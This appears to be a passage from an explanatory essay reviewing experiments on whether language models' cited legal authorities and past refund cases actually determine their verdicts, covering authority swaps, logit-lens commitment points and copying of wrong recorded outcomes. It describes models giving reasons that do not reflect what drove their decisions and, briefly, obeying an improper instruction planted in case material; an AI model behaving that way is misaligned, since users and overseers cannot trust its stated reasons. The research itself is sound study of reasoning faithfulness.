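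An experimenter could combine planting with a contradiction test to separate what determines the citation from what determines the verdict. In one set of runs, she would plant the phrase in a case the model did not originally cite. In another, she would reverse the outcome of the case it did cite. If the planted phrase attracts the citation but the verdict changes only when she reverses the outcome of the originally cited case, then the model used one precedent and could be led to cite another.

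## Does the verdict change when the named legal authority is swapped?

Legal questions allow a more direct check on a stated reason than moving phrases between passages does. Sadhu and colleagues kept each case's facts the same and swapped the legal authority. They tested seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, all from or built on the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They told each model to reason step by step, name the legal authority it relied on, and end with a verdict in a fixed format.

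They used four datasets and changed something different in each. The ranges below run from the lowest model to the highest.

| Dataset | What the model decides | What the researchers changed | Answers that named the authority | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | Whether the facts violate an article of the European Convention on Human Rights | The article | 80.0–100% | 31.0–65.5% |
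| SCOTUS | Whether a US Supreme Court opinion is mainly about a given area of law | The area of law | 66.7–100% | 30.0–76.7% |
| ContractNLI | Whether a confidentiality agreement contains a given obligation | The obligation | 70.0–100% | 43.3–50.0% |
| CaseHOLD | Which of five holdings a cited US case stands for | The name of the cited case | Not reported | 0.0–21.7% |

The naming figures come from the six smaller models and the first pair of authorities that the researchers tried in each dataset.

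Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming the right authority is a poor guide to whether the verdict depends on it. This seems right, but the naming rates would have been high whatever the models did with the law. In the first three datasets, the question already contained the authority and the instructions required the model to name one, so it only had to repeat part of the question. These models didn't have to choose among authorities, as a model does when it cites one of three past refunds.

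*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) describes a test with ordinary documents in which Llama-3.1-70B had to choose the document in its prompt whose removal would change its decision most. Across 200 yes-or-no questions, its choice matched the result of actually removing each document only 26 per cent of the time. Some mismatches may be harmless, because two documents can have nearly equal effects.

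### Article 8 and Article 3

Sadhu and colleagues illustrate their method with a made-up case in which staff read a prisoner's private medical letters without his consent. They first ask the model whether this violates Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life, and then whether the same facts violate Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A typical model names the article in its opening sentence each time, and finds a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3. The researchers count this as a changed verdict.

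A lawyer would have changed her verdict too, since reading someone's letters invades his privacy but is hardly torture. The edit changed the legal question along with the authority. The different verdicts therefore show that the model responded to the question, but they don't show that a case it chose to cite affected its decision.

Each model judged 30 cases for this pair of articles, half with a violation of Article 8 and half without. The table gives the results for the five models that went through every check. The last column comes from a separate sample of cases in which the court found a violation of exactly one of the two articles.

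| Share of verdicts that changed | Article 8 replaced by Article 3 (95% interval) | Question reworded | Article 8 replaced by a made-up authority | Article 3 swap where the right answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% (14.8–51.9) | 13.8% | 43.3% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.0% (13.8–48.3) | 13.8% | 51.7% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% (41.4–75.9) | 23.3% | 46.4% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7% (22.2–59.3) | 14.8% | 17.9% | 21.4% |
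| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7% (20.0–56.7) | 16.7% | 10.0% | 43.3% |

For all five models, replacing the article changed more verdicts than rewording the question did, so sensitivity to phrasing probably doesn't explain the whole effect of the swap.

The made-up authority is harder to interpret because it isn't a simple measure of noise. "No violation" is the sensible verdict on a provision that doesn't exist, and since half the cases in the sample have a violation, giving that verdict every time would change about half the verdicts. Both Qwen models came close to this, changing more verdicts than they did for Article 3. Gemma changed only 10 per cent, so it probably kept finding violations of an authority with no legal standing. That would be clearer evidence than anything in the Article 3 column that the verdict doesn't depend on the named authority.

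When the researchers used Article 6 (fair trial) and Article 14 (discrimination) instead, the verdict-change rate rose for all five models, to between 46.4 and 65.5 per cent. The rate reflects the pair of questions as well as the model, so a single number would be a misleading measure of Qwen's dependence on legal authority.

Neither size nor legal training made much difference on the human rights cases. Llama-3.3-70B changed 40.0 per cent of its verdicts between Articles 8 and 3, in the middle of the smaller models' range. Legal-Δ-14B, a model trained for legal reasoning, changed 33.3 per cent. Sadhu and colleagues had to rebuild this model from partial files, so it may differ from the original. On the Supreme Court opinions, these two models had the highest rates, 76.7 per cent for Llama and 70.0 per cent for Legal-Δ. None of the seven models tested is a frontier model, and the results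 may not hold for larger models.

Five of the models were also more likely to give the verdict that an improper instruction in the case material called for than to change their verdict when the article changed.

### How many verdicts ought to change?

Some prisoners have a good claim under both articles and others under neither, so the verdict should not change in every case. The right target for the change rate depends on how many cases in the sample have different correct answers under the two authorities, and a rate of 45 per cent is not necessarily a failure.

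Sadhu and colleagues asked six models whether each of 30 confidentiality agreements requires the recipient to give notice if the law compels it to disclose a secret, and then whether the same agreement forbids soliciting the other side's people. The correct answers differed for 12 agreements, so a model that answered every question correctly would have changed its verdict 40 per cent of the time. The six models changed theirs 43.3 to 50.0 per cent of the time. Taken alone, these rates give no reason to think the models responded too little to the change of clause.

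The problem shows only in which verdicts changed. Qwen3-8B changed 13 of its 30 verdicts. It changed its verdict on 8 of the 12 agreements that required a change (67 per cent) and on 5 of the 18 that didn't (28 per cent). It evidently responded to the clause, but unreliably in both directions. Gemma-3-12B and Legal-Δ-14B had the same counts.

The target is higher on the Supreme Court task, where a perfect model would change at least half of its verdicts. Each opinion in the dataset has one main area of law, and half the opinions in the sample were about criminal procedure. For those, the right answer changes from yes to no when the question is about economic activity instead. Three of the seven models changed fewer than half of their verdicts, and Qwen3-14B changed only 30.0 per cent.

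For both the human rights cases and the Supreme Court opinions, Sadhu and colleagues drew samples in which the two questions always had different correct answers, so a perfect model would change every verdict. The five models they tested changed between 21.4 and 53.3 per cent of their verdicts on the human rights cases and between 33.3 and 66.7 per cent on the opinions. Whenever a model kept the same verdict, it got one of the two questions wrong.

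But a wrong answer can be an honest legal mistake by a model that did consult the authority. Suppose a model considers each article properly, reaches the right verdict with probability *a*, and makes its mistakes independently. Its verdict changes if it gets both questions right or both wrong:

P(verdict changes) = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

With *a* = 0.8, this gives 0.68. A model that always used the law but was right only 80% of the time would still leave about a third of its verdicts unchanged, so some of the shortfall reflects limited skill rather than unfaithfulness.

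Independent mistakes probably don't explain all of the repeated verdicts. Qwen3-8B was right on 88.9 per cent of the Article 8 questions it answered in the main sample, so if its mistakes were independent, its verdict should have changed about 80 per cent of the time. The actual rate was 48.1 per cent. Across the human rights cases and the Supreme Court opinions, the observed rate is below the predicted one in all ten combinations of model and case type, though for Llama-3.1-8B on the human rights cases the difference is only four points. The comparison is rough, because the accuracy figures come from a different sample and cover only the original authority. The models may have formed a view of the facts (for example, that the applicant was treated badly) and given the same verdict whichever article the question mentioned, or they may simply have leaned towards one verdict.

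### A precedent's name without its holding

Only CaseHOLD involves a precedent. Its items come from US court opinions that cite an earlier case and summarise that case's holding in brackets. The model sees the text without the summary and has to pick the summary from five candidates.

An item in Arvin (2025), *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, shows how much the text around a citation can reveal about the correct holding. The passage concerns the Coast Guard's power to stop and search ships, and it cites *United States v. Wright-Barker* for a more intrusive search on the basis of reasonable suspicion. One candidate holding is that a reasonable-suspicion requirement for searches on the high seas survives constitutional scrutiny, while another concerns strip searches of prisoners. All eight models that Arvin tested chose the first, which is correct, but a reader who had never heard of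 *Wright-Barker* would probably have chosen it too.

In an item like this one, Sadhu and colleagues would replace only the name *United States v. Wright-Barker*. Their software found a precedent's name in 24 of the 30 excerpts. Qwen3-8B never changed its choice after the replacement. Llama-3-8B, the most sensitive model, changed 21.7 per cent of its choices, with an interval from 8.7 to 39.1 per cent. Across the six models tested on this task, the percentages correspond to 14 changes in 131 usable comparisons, or about 11 per cent.

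The reported interval for Qwen3-8B, from zero to zero, is misleading. The researchers computed it by repeatedly sampling from the observed results, and because none of the 18 choices changed, no sample could contain a change. An exact calculation for 0 out of 18 puts the upper limit at about 18 per cent, so the model could easily be as sensitive to the name as most of the others.

Arvin had earlier made a similar edit on a much larger scale to test whether models did well on CaseHOLD because they had memorised the cases. GPT-4o mini rewrote the excerpts with fictitious names and citations, changing volume numbers, years and even jurisdictions while keeping the legal discussion. The edit typically altered about a tenth of the text. On the 5,314-item test set, 88 per cent of the answers stayed the same, and the F1 score (averaged over the five answer positions) fell only from 0.744 to 0.728.

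In Arvin's test, 12 per cent of answers changed, close to the 11 per cent in the smaller study. Arvin's test had enough items to keep the sampling error under one percentage point. Neither experiment reworded the CaseHOLD excerpts while leaving the names alone, so some answers may have changed simply because the prompt was edited. If so, the names themselves affected even fewer than 12 per cent of the answers.

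The name may be redundant given the surrounding text, so these results don't show that models ignore the precedents they cite. The name might matter more in harder items. Arvin prints one about telephone charges in which the passage around the citation contains few clues, and the eight models gave three different answers.

CaseHOLD also hides the precedent's holding, the part that should matter most, because the holding is the answer the model has to find. An experimenter therefore can't reverse it and measure the effect on a verdict. The model also identifies what an earlier court cited a case for, rather than deciding a new dispute. Sadhu and colleagues therefore tested whether a precedent's name affects which holding the model chooses and, in the other three tasks, whether the model gives a different answer to a different legal question. They didn't test whether a precedent's holding affects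 the verdict in a later case.

### Reading the verdict before the model writes it

Sadhu and colleagues also tried to find out when each model settled on a verdict. At each token, a model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which its output layer converts into probabilities for the next token. The researchers used a technique called the logit lens, applying this conversion at the end of every sentence of the model's reasoning to see which verdict the model would favour if it had to give one there.

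For the Supreme Court and contract tasks, the researchers compared the probabilities of YES and NO, and for CaseHOLD they compared the probabilities of the five answer numbers. The human rights verdicts take several tokens to write, so there they sorted the 200 most probable next tokens into words suggesting a violation and words suggesting none. In Qwen3-8B's runs, words suggesting no violation made up about 80 per cent of the total whatever the case, and the researchers corrected for this.

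They counted a verdict as favoured at a sentence only if it scored at least 1.5 times as high as the runner-up. The model had *committed* at the earliest sentence from which the favoured verdict stayed the same to the end. Writing ℓ₁ to ℓₙ for the verdicts favoured at each of *n* sentences:

commitment = the smallest *i* for which ℓᵢ = ℓᵢ₊₁ = … = ℓₙ

If a model favours neither answer after its first sentence, NO after the second and YES from the third to the sixth, it committed at the third. The result for a single case can be fragile. Without the correction for common words, the commitment point moved in 8 of Qwen3-8B's 30 human rights cases.

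For every model and every pair of authorities, the authority's name came before the verdict. The opposite order would have suggested that the model added the authority after settling on a verdict.

This is weak evidence that the models consulted the law before deciding, because the method could hardly have given another result. The models nearly always restated the authority in their opening sentence, because the question contained it and the instructions required it, and the first measurement came only at the end of that sentence. A model could have settled on its verdict while reading the prompt, and the measurements would have looked the same. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge this and add that naming an authority first doesn't mean that naming it caused the commitment.

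They guess that the models first repeat the authority in a routine opening, then decide largely from patterns in the facts. This would explain why verdicts changed less often than they should have, but models that process the authority carefully and misapply it could produce the same result.

If naming the authority again after committing were a sign of use, models that did so more often should also have changed their verdicts more often when the authority was swapped. On the Supreme Court opinions, the opposite happened at the extremes. Qwen3-14B mentioned the area of law again in every case but had the lowest rate of changed verdicts, 30.0 per cent. Llama-3.3-70B mentioned it again in 10 per cent of cases and had the highest rate, 76.7 per cent. A model can use an authority without repeating its name, and what it writes after committing may have little effect on the verdict.

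Accurately detecting information in a model's internal state doesn't show how the model uses it. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of three small open models to detect 26 factors that lawyers use to compare trade-secret cases, such as whether the owner took any security measures. The classifiers separated passages with and without each factor almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.998.

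But a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the passages did nearly as well, so the hidden states may have contained little more than the wording. Zhang and Ashley also didn't test whether any of the factors affected a legal conclusion. Sadhu and colleagues suggest activation patching, which would test more directly whether a model uses an authority, but they haven't tried it.

### Edits with one right answer

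The main difficulty with swapping authorities is knowing which verdicts should change. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using tasks outside law in which a fixed rule determines the answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements true or false, each worth a set number of points, and then gives the total. The researchers change one of the marks and ask for the total again. The new total follows by addition, so a model that repeats the old total has not followed the edited checklist.

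They tested twelve open models on this and three other tasks: checking claims, checking statements against tables, and predicting the output of short programs. They recorded how often a model's answer agreed with its own checklist or other working, and how often it agreed both before and after the edit. On three of the four tasks, the second figure averaged roughly 20 percentage points lower.

The drop was often largest when the model could find the answer without the checklist. Qwen3-32B's grades agreed with its checklist 85 per cent of the time before the edit, and 75 per cent of the time both before and after. When it checked claims, the figures were 85 and 50 per cent. On computer programs, where it could ignore the edited working and recompute the output from the code, they were 66 and 24 per cent. A refund model could likewise ignore the past cases when the written policy is enough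 to reach a verdict.

An unchanged answer isn't always a fault, though. The standard instructions didn't mention that someone might edit the model's working, so there was some reason for it to rely on the original facts over a checklist that contradicted them. Instructions to give the checklist priority had mixed results. With the strongest one, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that passed both checks rose from 52 to 63 per cent on chemistry grading but fell from 31 to 21 per cent on checking claims.

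When the model passed its checklist to a program that calculated the answer, the gap shrank to less than three percentage points in most combinations. The model only had to copy the edited checklist correctly. Like the voting system that Lu and colleagues built for content moderation, this setup makes the answer depend on the recorded information by construction. It therefore provides little evidence of how a model would weigh that information if it had to decide for itself.

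Somov and colleagues also trained two models to prefer answers that followed the edits. The share of Qwen3-8B's chemistry grades that passed both checks rose from 52 to 73 per cent. On claim checking, the same kind of training raised the model's accuracy from 63 to 92 per cent but did not make it rely more on the working it showed, since the share of answers that passed both checks stayed at about 30 per cent.

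There is rarely a formula for turning a precedent into a verdict, so a comparable legal test needs someone to judge beforehand which edits matter. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) does this for a system that predicts which statutes govern a case. It separates factual edits that should change the prediction from those that shouldn't, and scores the system on both. The same method could work for past refunds if an expert first marked which changes to a past case should affect the new claim.

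Venkateshwar Reddy Jambula's *FACET* (2026) also edits facts, in US tort cases (claims for wrongful harm). It tests whether changing a fact changes which factors the model's explanation lists as important. According to Sadhu and colleagues' summary, the explanations changed for moderately well-established legal factors but not for the most established ones, possibly because the textbook factors appear in so many tort cases in the training data that a model lists them whatever the facts are.

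Altering the content of a legal source is the edit closest to changing a precedent's holding. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) did this with EU legislation. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of legal acts, such as a regulation and a later one that repeals it, and gave models the text of both. They then altered the text to suggest a wrong answer without stating it, for example by changing the date a rule took effect or which act ranked above the other.

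The models, especially the larger ones, tended to rely too much on the altered texts, even though the instructions allowed them to disregard anything that looked misleading. Molfetta and colleagues count this as a weakness, and it is one for a lawyer who needs to know what EU law actually requires. But a model that changes its answer when the regulation's text changes is behaving as Wallat and colleagues expect when a citation is faithful. The content of a legal source can evidently affect an answer even if its name has little effect, and whether this is desirable depends on if the source should be followed.

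## Do a precedent's facts or its recorded outcome move the decision?

Yao and colleagues varied the facts and the recorded outcomes of past refund cases separately to find out which affects a new verdict. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the Steam request in one of six runs without past cases, and in none of six when the three past cases ended in "Decision: DENY". It approved the request in all six runs when the researchers changed those lines to "Decision: APPROVE", and in none when they deleted the lines and left only the facts.

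### Crossing facts with outcomes

The main experiment covered 65 requests under nine public policies. The researchers paraphrased each policy into five or six numbered rules. The policies included those of Steam, Airbnb, eBay, Best Buy and Southwest Airlines, and the US tax authority's rules for waiving penalties. One person, without help from a model, wrote 310 requests meant to be hard to decide. DeepSeek then decided each request four times without seeing any past cases, and the researchers kept the 65 that it approved one, two or three times.

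Four runs are a rough filter, because a request that the model approves 90 per cent of the time would still pass the filter with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴, or about 34 per cent. Some of the 65 were therefore probably not very close calls.

For each request, the same person wrote six near-copies by changing one to five details. Under the rules, three deserved approval (the approvable cases) and three deserved denial (the deniable cases). For the Steam request, the approvable cases had playing times of 40 to 90 minutes, inside the two-hour limit. Three human annotators later judged 20 of the 390 near-copies without seeing these classifications, and agreed with all 20.

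The model saw either the three approvable cases or the three deniable ones. The cases shown either all ended in APPROVE, all ended in DENY, or had no decision line. In two of these six combinations, the recorded outcomes were wrong under the rules. The new request, the rules and the instructions were the same in all six combinations. With six runs per request, each combination produced 390 verdicts.

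| Share of requests approved | Approvable past cases | Deniable past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases recorded as APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| No recorded outcome | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Past cases recorded as DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Without any past cases, the model approved 55.1 per cent.

The outcome effect is the rise in approval when the recorded outcomes change from DENY to APPROVE, averaged over the two sets of facts:

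outcome effect = ½ × [(44.1 − 5.6) + (73.6 − 28.7)] = 41.7 percentage points

The facts contrast is the difference in approval between approvable and deniable cases when neither has a recorded outcome:

facts contrast = 33.1 − 59.2 = −26.1 points, or −26.2 before rounding

The 95 per cent intervals are 31.3 to 52.0 for the outcome effect and −40.0 to −12.8 for the facts contrast. They are approximate because there were only nine policies, but the outcome effect was positive and the facts contrast was negative in all nine.

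Changing the precedents' facts had a stranger effect than changing their recorded outcomes, which the model unsurprisingly followed. The model approved fewer requests after reading about similar customers who deserved approval than after reading about similar customers who didn't.

### Other models and formats

The researchers repeated the whole experiment on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. They also measured the outcome effect using 34 requests and the policies of six fictional organisations, and included Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 in that test.

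| Percentage points (95% interval) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome effect, fictional policies | +53.7 (40.7 to 66.7) | +31.2 (18.4 to 44.6) | +30.9 (16.9 to 45.7) |
| Outcome effect, public policies | +41.7 (31.3 to 52.0) | +32.7 (22.2 to 41.9) | Not tested |
| Facts contrast, public policies | −26.2 (−40.0 to −12.8) | −21.0 (−35.4 to −9.5) | Not tested |

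All the requests were close calls for DeepSeek, but many weren't for the other models. Without past cases, Luna gave the same verdict in all six runs on 45 of the 65 public-policy requests. Even on those 45, changing the recorded outcomes of near-copies moved its approval rate by 27.2 points (interval 17.4 to 37.0), so near-copies can evidently change verdicts that had been consistent without them.

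Letting DeepSeek reason at length before it answered reduced the outcome effect on the fictional policies from 55.1 to 37.5 points. But reasoning also lowered its approval rate when it was shown no past cases, from 54.4 to 25.0 per cent, which may account for part of the reduction. It made no detectable difference whether the past cases appeared in a user's message, one of the model's own earlier messages or a lookup tool's result.

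### Why approvable cases might lower approval

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the facts contrast. The first, which they call discriminative inference, is that the model may infer from the approvable cases what the new request lacks. For example, a customer who played for three hours stands out as over the limit next to three customers who played for less than two hours. The second, which they call a contrast bias, is that the approvable cases may raise the standard the model applies, so that an ordinary request looks weak beside strong ones regardless of what it lacks.

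Both explanations fit the finding that most of the contrast came from the approvable cases. The researchers compared each set with an empty lookup, in which the tool reported finding no past cases. Adding the approvable cases without outcomes lowered approval by 22.3 points, while adding the deniable ones raised it by 6.7 points, with an interval that includes zero.

To test whether the approvable cases merely helped the model notice good reasons for denial, a correction an operator might welcome, the annotators decided 40 of the 65 requests from the written policy alone. They agreed on approval for 19, denial for 20, and "insufficient information" for one. The facts contrast was −24.6 points on the requests they approved and −23.3 on those they denied, whereas a correction should lower approval mainly on requests that people would deny.

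With so few requests, the contrast could still differ by 20 points or more between the two groups. But the interval for the requests that people approved runs from −40.4 to −10.5. The approvable cases moved the model away from the human answer on those requests, so the contrast cannot be only a correction.

The annotation doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict lower approval on requests that people would approve. A model that infers what a request lacks may count a missing detail against the customer even when the rules don't make that detail decisive.

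*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern when models rated how well passages answered a search query. The models generally scored the same passages lower after highly relevant passages than after irrelevant ones. Two OpenAI models did this in every set-up, but one Llama model did the opposite in the longest batches. The highly relevant passages seem to have raised the standard the models applied, though a model could also have given the later passages lower scores because they lacked the exact answer that the earlier ones contained.

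To separate the explanations, an experimenter needs approvable cases that don't show what the new request lacks. Yao and colleagues suggest using cases that qualify under different rules from the request's approvable near-copies. Suppose a shop refunds any return within 30 days, refunds faulty goods at any time, and uses its discretion for everything else. A customer returns a coat after 40 days. The coat's approvable near-copies would be returns within 30 days, so the experimenter would instead show the model refunds for faulty goods. If approval still falls, the researchers would take that as evidence of a raised bar, since refunds for faulty goods don't depend on the return date.

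That conclusion seems slightly premature, because the model might be responding to the fact that the coat isn't faulty. Nearly any case that merits approval has some favourable fact that a borderline request lacks. The result would be easier to interpret if approval didn't fall, since any strong case should lower approval if strong precedents make the model stricter in general.

### Borrowed precedents and clearer cases

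The near-copies were much closer to the request than the precedents most archives could supply. A further DeepSeek experiment tested each of the 65 requests with its own near-copies and, in separate runs, with the near-copies of another request under the same policy.

| Percentage points (95% interval) | Own near-copies | Another request's near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome effect | +42.7 (31.5 to 53.4) | +9.0 (0.0 to 16.5) |
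| Facts contrast | −29.0 (−42.8 to −15.2) | −22.3 (−34.8 to −9.3) |

The outcome effect was about a fifth as large with the borrowed cases as with the near-copies, and the facts contrast was about three-quarters as large. The two sets of cases also differed in which rules they involved, so similarity may not explain the whole drop. Still, an operator whose search returns loosely related cases should probably expect an outcome effect closer to 9 points than to 43.

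They don't settle the question about the facts contrast either. For 52 of the 65 requests, every borrowed approvable case relied on a rule also used in one of the request's own approvable near-copies, so the model could still get from those cases what the request lacked.

*Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar result in older models, which it called the copying effect. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was given a set of labelled customer reviews that included the one it had to classify. It repeated the attached label 90.8 per cent of the time when the label was right and 73.9 per cent when it was wrong. Wrong labels on similar reviews also did more damage than wrong labels on randomly chosen ones. A refund model given a precedent nearly identical to its case may likewise be partly copying the recorded outcome.

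Yao and colleagues also tested whether recorded outcomes matter when a request isn't a close call. They added borrowed precedents to 72 requests, most of which DeepSeek had approved every time or denied every time. The outcome effect was 4.0 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 7.8. Its p-value of 0.0504 narrowly missed the researchers' own criterion. For the 65 close calls, the effect in the same test was 11.5 points.

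The effect may be small partly because the precedents were borrowed, and borrowed precedents did little even on close calls. No test paired these clearer requests with their own near-copies, but Luna's results suggest that near-copies would have moved the decision on more of them.

A test on 24 cases whose answers could be computed, for example by counting days against a 14-day limit, was inconclusive. DeepSeek was right 79.9 per cent of the time without precedents, 93.8 per cent with three precedents whose outcomes were recorded correctly, and 81.2 per cent with three whose outcomes were recorded wrongly. The interval for the difference between correct and wrong outcomes runs from −1.5 to 31.9 points, which includes zero.

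### Wrong labels in earlier research

Researchers debated the effect of wrong outcomes in a prompt several years before anyone tried the experiment on refund claims. In few-shot prompting, a user gives a model solved examples, such as film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", before the real question. The label corresponds to a precedent's recorded outcome.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels on the examples in prompts with random ones. They tested six models, including the original GPT-3, on 26 datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. They concluded that the examples mainly showed the model what the inputs looked like, which labels were possible and what format to use.

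Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels instead of randomising them. When every example had the wrong label, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so the model must have followed the reversed labels. Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers. Google's PaLM models also followed reversed labels less after training on written instructions, so one might expect a modern assistant to ignore a wrong past outcome.

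The two results can be reconciled. When there are two possible labels, about half of the random ones are correct and the wrong ones don't all favour the same answer, whereas reversed labels are consistently wrong. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, also found that random labels did more harm than accuracy had suggested. The probability that a model gave to the right answer often dropped even when the model's answer stayed the same. The harm grew with the number of examples and tended to be greater in larger models.

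*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and reported that they could never override the usual meaning of a label. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero, but this rate would be zero for any model because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which no answer can do. Accuracy is more useful. With eight reversed examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 47.4 per cent of one set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.5 per cent with correct examples, so it was following the reversed labels about half the time.

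In Yao and colleagues' main experiments, the recorded outcomes all agreed, which may have made their effect unusually strong. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models eight examples that all had the same label, then a question whose right answer was the other label. The models got at most 12 per cent right, compared with 51 to 86 per cent when the labels were balanced. For the largest, Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 42 per cent with seven misleading labels and zero with eight. These were base models, which haven't been trained to act as assistants, and they had no written rules to apply. A refund model is unlikely to behave so mechanically, but two approvals and a denial might have much less than two-thirds of the effect of three approvals.

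The refund experiments combined several conditions that favour a large outcome effect: close calls, near-copies and unanimous outcomes. The models also had written rules and instructions to apply them, which should have reduced the effect, but they still used outcomes that broke the rules.

### Re-deciding the stored cases

Yao and colleagues tested a way to catch wrong outcomes in the archive before they can influence a new verdict. A model decides each retrieved case again from its facts, without seeing the recorded outcome, and its decision replaces that outcome in the prompt. They built an archive of 468 cases under the fictional policies, reversed up to half of the outcomes, and used BM25 to retrieve three past cases for each of the 34 requests.

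The check missed its preset goal of removing at least 70 per cent of the shift in verdicts caused by wrong outcomes when a quarter of the archive was wrong. Depending on the version, it removed an estimated 31 to 50 per cent, and every interval included zero. However, this measure also counted the checking model's own mistakes as wrong outcomes, including those the model would have made even with a perfect archive.

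The researchers then ran an unplanned analysis that counted only movement in the direction of the reversed outcomes. The table shows that movement in percentage points, compared with verdicts based on a correct archive. In one condition they reversed the outcomes of randomly chosen cases, and in the other they reversed the outcomes of the cases that the search ranked highest.

| What DeepSeek saw | A quarter wrong, at random | A quarter wrong, highest-ranked |
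|---|---|---|
| Stored outcomes | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| Stored outcomes, with an instruction to work them out again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| Outcomes re-decided by DeepSeek, one case at a time | −2.0 | 4.9 |
| Outcomes re-decided by Claude Haiku 5.5, one case at a time | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Facts without outcomes | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| No past cases | 7.8 | 18.6 |

The bottom row isn't zero because taking away correct outcomes changes verdicts as well.

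By these estimates, re-deciding the cases removed most of the influence of the wrong outcomes. Telling the model to work out the past outcomes itself removed much less, particularly when the wrong cases ranked highest. When the errors were random, deleting the outcomes worked about as well as re-deciding the cases. Deletion needs no extra model calls, but the facts contrast can still affect the model's verdict. The comparison also slightly favours DeepSeek as the checker, since DeepSeek had already confirmed the correct outcomes of 288 of the 468 cases.

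### Opposed effects in a removal test

A removal test deletes a precedent's facts and outcome together, so it measures only their combined effect. The approval rates from the main experiment show how much this combined measurement can hide. In the table below, the archive records the correct outcomes, APPROVE for approvable cases and DENY for deniable ones.

| Percentage points | Three approvable cases | Three deniable cases |
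|---|---|---|
| Approval without past cases | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Change after adding the facts | −22.0 | +4.1 |
| Further change after adding the outcomes | +11.0 | −30.5 |
| Approval with the full cases | 44.1 | 28.7 |

The outcomes of the three approved cases raised approval by 11 points, as expected, but their facts lowered it by 22. Deleting the cases would therefore raise approval by 11 points, and an experimenter might conclude from this that the model reacts against precedent. If the outcomes had added 22 points, deleting the cases would have changed nothing on average, and she might have concluded that the model ignored them.

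A substitution test can mislead in the same way. Replacing three correctly denied cases with three correctly approved ones raises approval by 15.4 points, from 28.7 to 44.1 per cent. This increase equals the outcome effect of 41.7 points minus a facts contrast of 26.3 points (averaged here over cases recorded as APPROVE and as DENY), so the test understates the outcome effect by more than half.

She can avoid this with two further edits. Deleting only the decision lines shows what the facts do by themselves, and reversing those lines shows what the outcomes do while the facts stay the same. She should also look at individual requests, because the effects vary between them. The Steam request showed no difference between the two sets of facts, because the model never approved it next to either set of cases without outcomes, and an approval rate of zero could not fall further.

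An operator who plans to delete whole cases still needs to know the combined effect of their facts and outcomes. But if that effect is near zero for three particular cases, she can't infer what would happen if someone corrected their recorded outcomes instead.

These experiments don't show whether a model's citations identify the precedents that affected its decision. Yao and colleagues measured the outcome effect and the facts contrast by changing all three cases together, so neither figure shows how much any one case mattered. They also asked the model to cite the written rules in its reason, but didn't require it to mention past cases. In the main experiment, when the prompt included past cases, only 48 of the 2,340 reasons contained a detail found only in those cases, although this check would miss a general phrase such as "as in similar past cases".

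To test the citations, an experimenter could ask the model which past case it relied on most, then reverse only that case's outcome and, in separate runs, only the outcome of a case it didn't name. The test would work better if the past cases had different outcomes to begin with. If three nearly identical cases had the same outcome, the two left unchanged might be enough to keep the verdict the same, whichever one was reversed.

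## Do models give a contrary precedent the weight it deserves?

A model that changes its verdict whenever someone flips the outcome of a past case depends on that outcome, but it may still be deciding badly. The recorded outcome may be wrong, a higher court may have overruled the case, or the case may differ from the new one in a way that justifies another result. A good lawyer would give such a precedent little weight, but she would follow a binding one even if she disliked it.

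The refund experiments of Yao and colleagues give a rough idea of how well a model distinguishes good precedents from bad ones. Half of the outcomes they attached to past cases were right under the written rules, and half were wrong. Compared with the same cases without outcomes, right approvals raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 11.0 percentage points and right denials lowered it by 30.5. Wrong approvals raised it by 14.4 points and wrong denials lowered it by 27.5. The average shift was about 21 points for both right and wrong outcomes, so the model gave the wrong ones as much weight as the right ones, although the prompt contained the rules it needed to tell them apart.

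### Testing whether a model can distinguish a precedent

Testing whether a model gives a precedent its proper weight requires two new cases, one that the precedent should decide and one that a lawyer could distinguish from it. An experimenter could use the trust-property example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which an earlier court made a recipient who had paid nothing give the property back. In both new cases the recipient also paid nothing, but in the second the recipient has since borrowed against the property.

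She runs both cases with and without the earlier ruling, and records how far the ruling lowers the probability that the model lets the recipient keep the property. Then:

discrimination = drop in the plain case − drop in the loan case

These invented results show why she needs both cases.

| Percentage points | Drop in the plain case | Drop in the loan case | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A obeys nearly any precedent | 80 | 75 | 5 |
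| Model B ignores precedents | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Model C distinguishes them | 75 | 10 | 65 |

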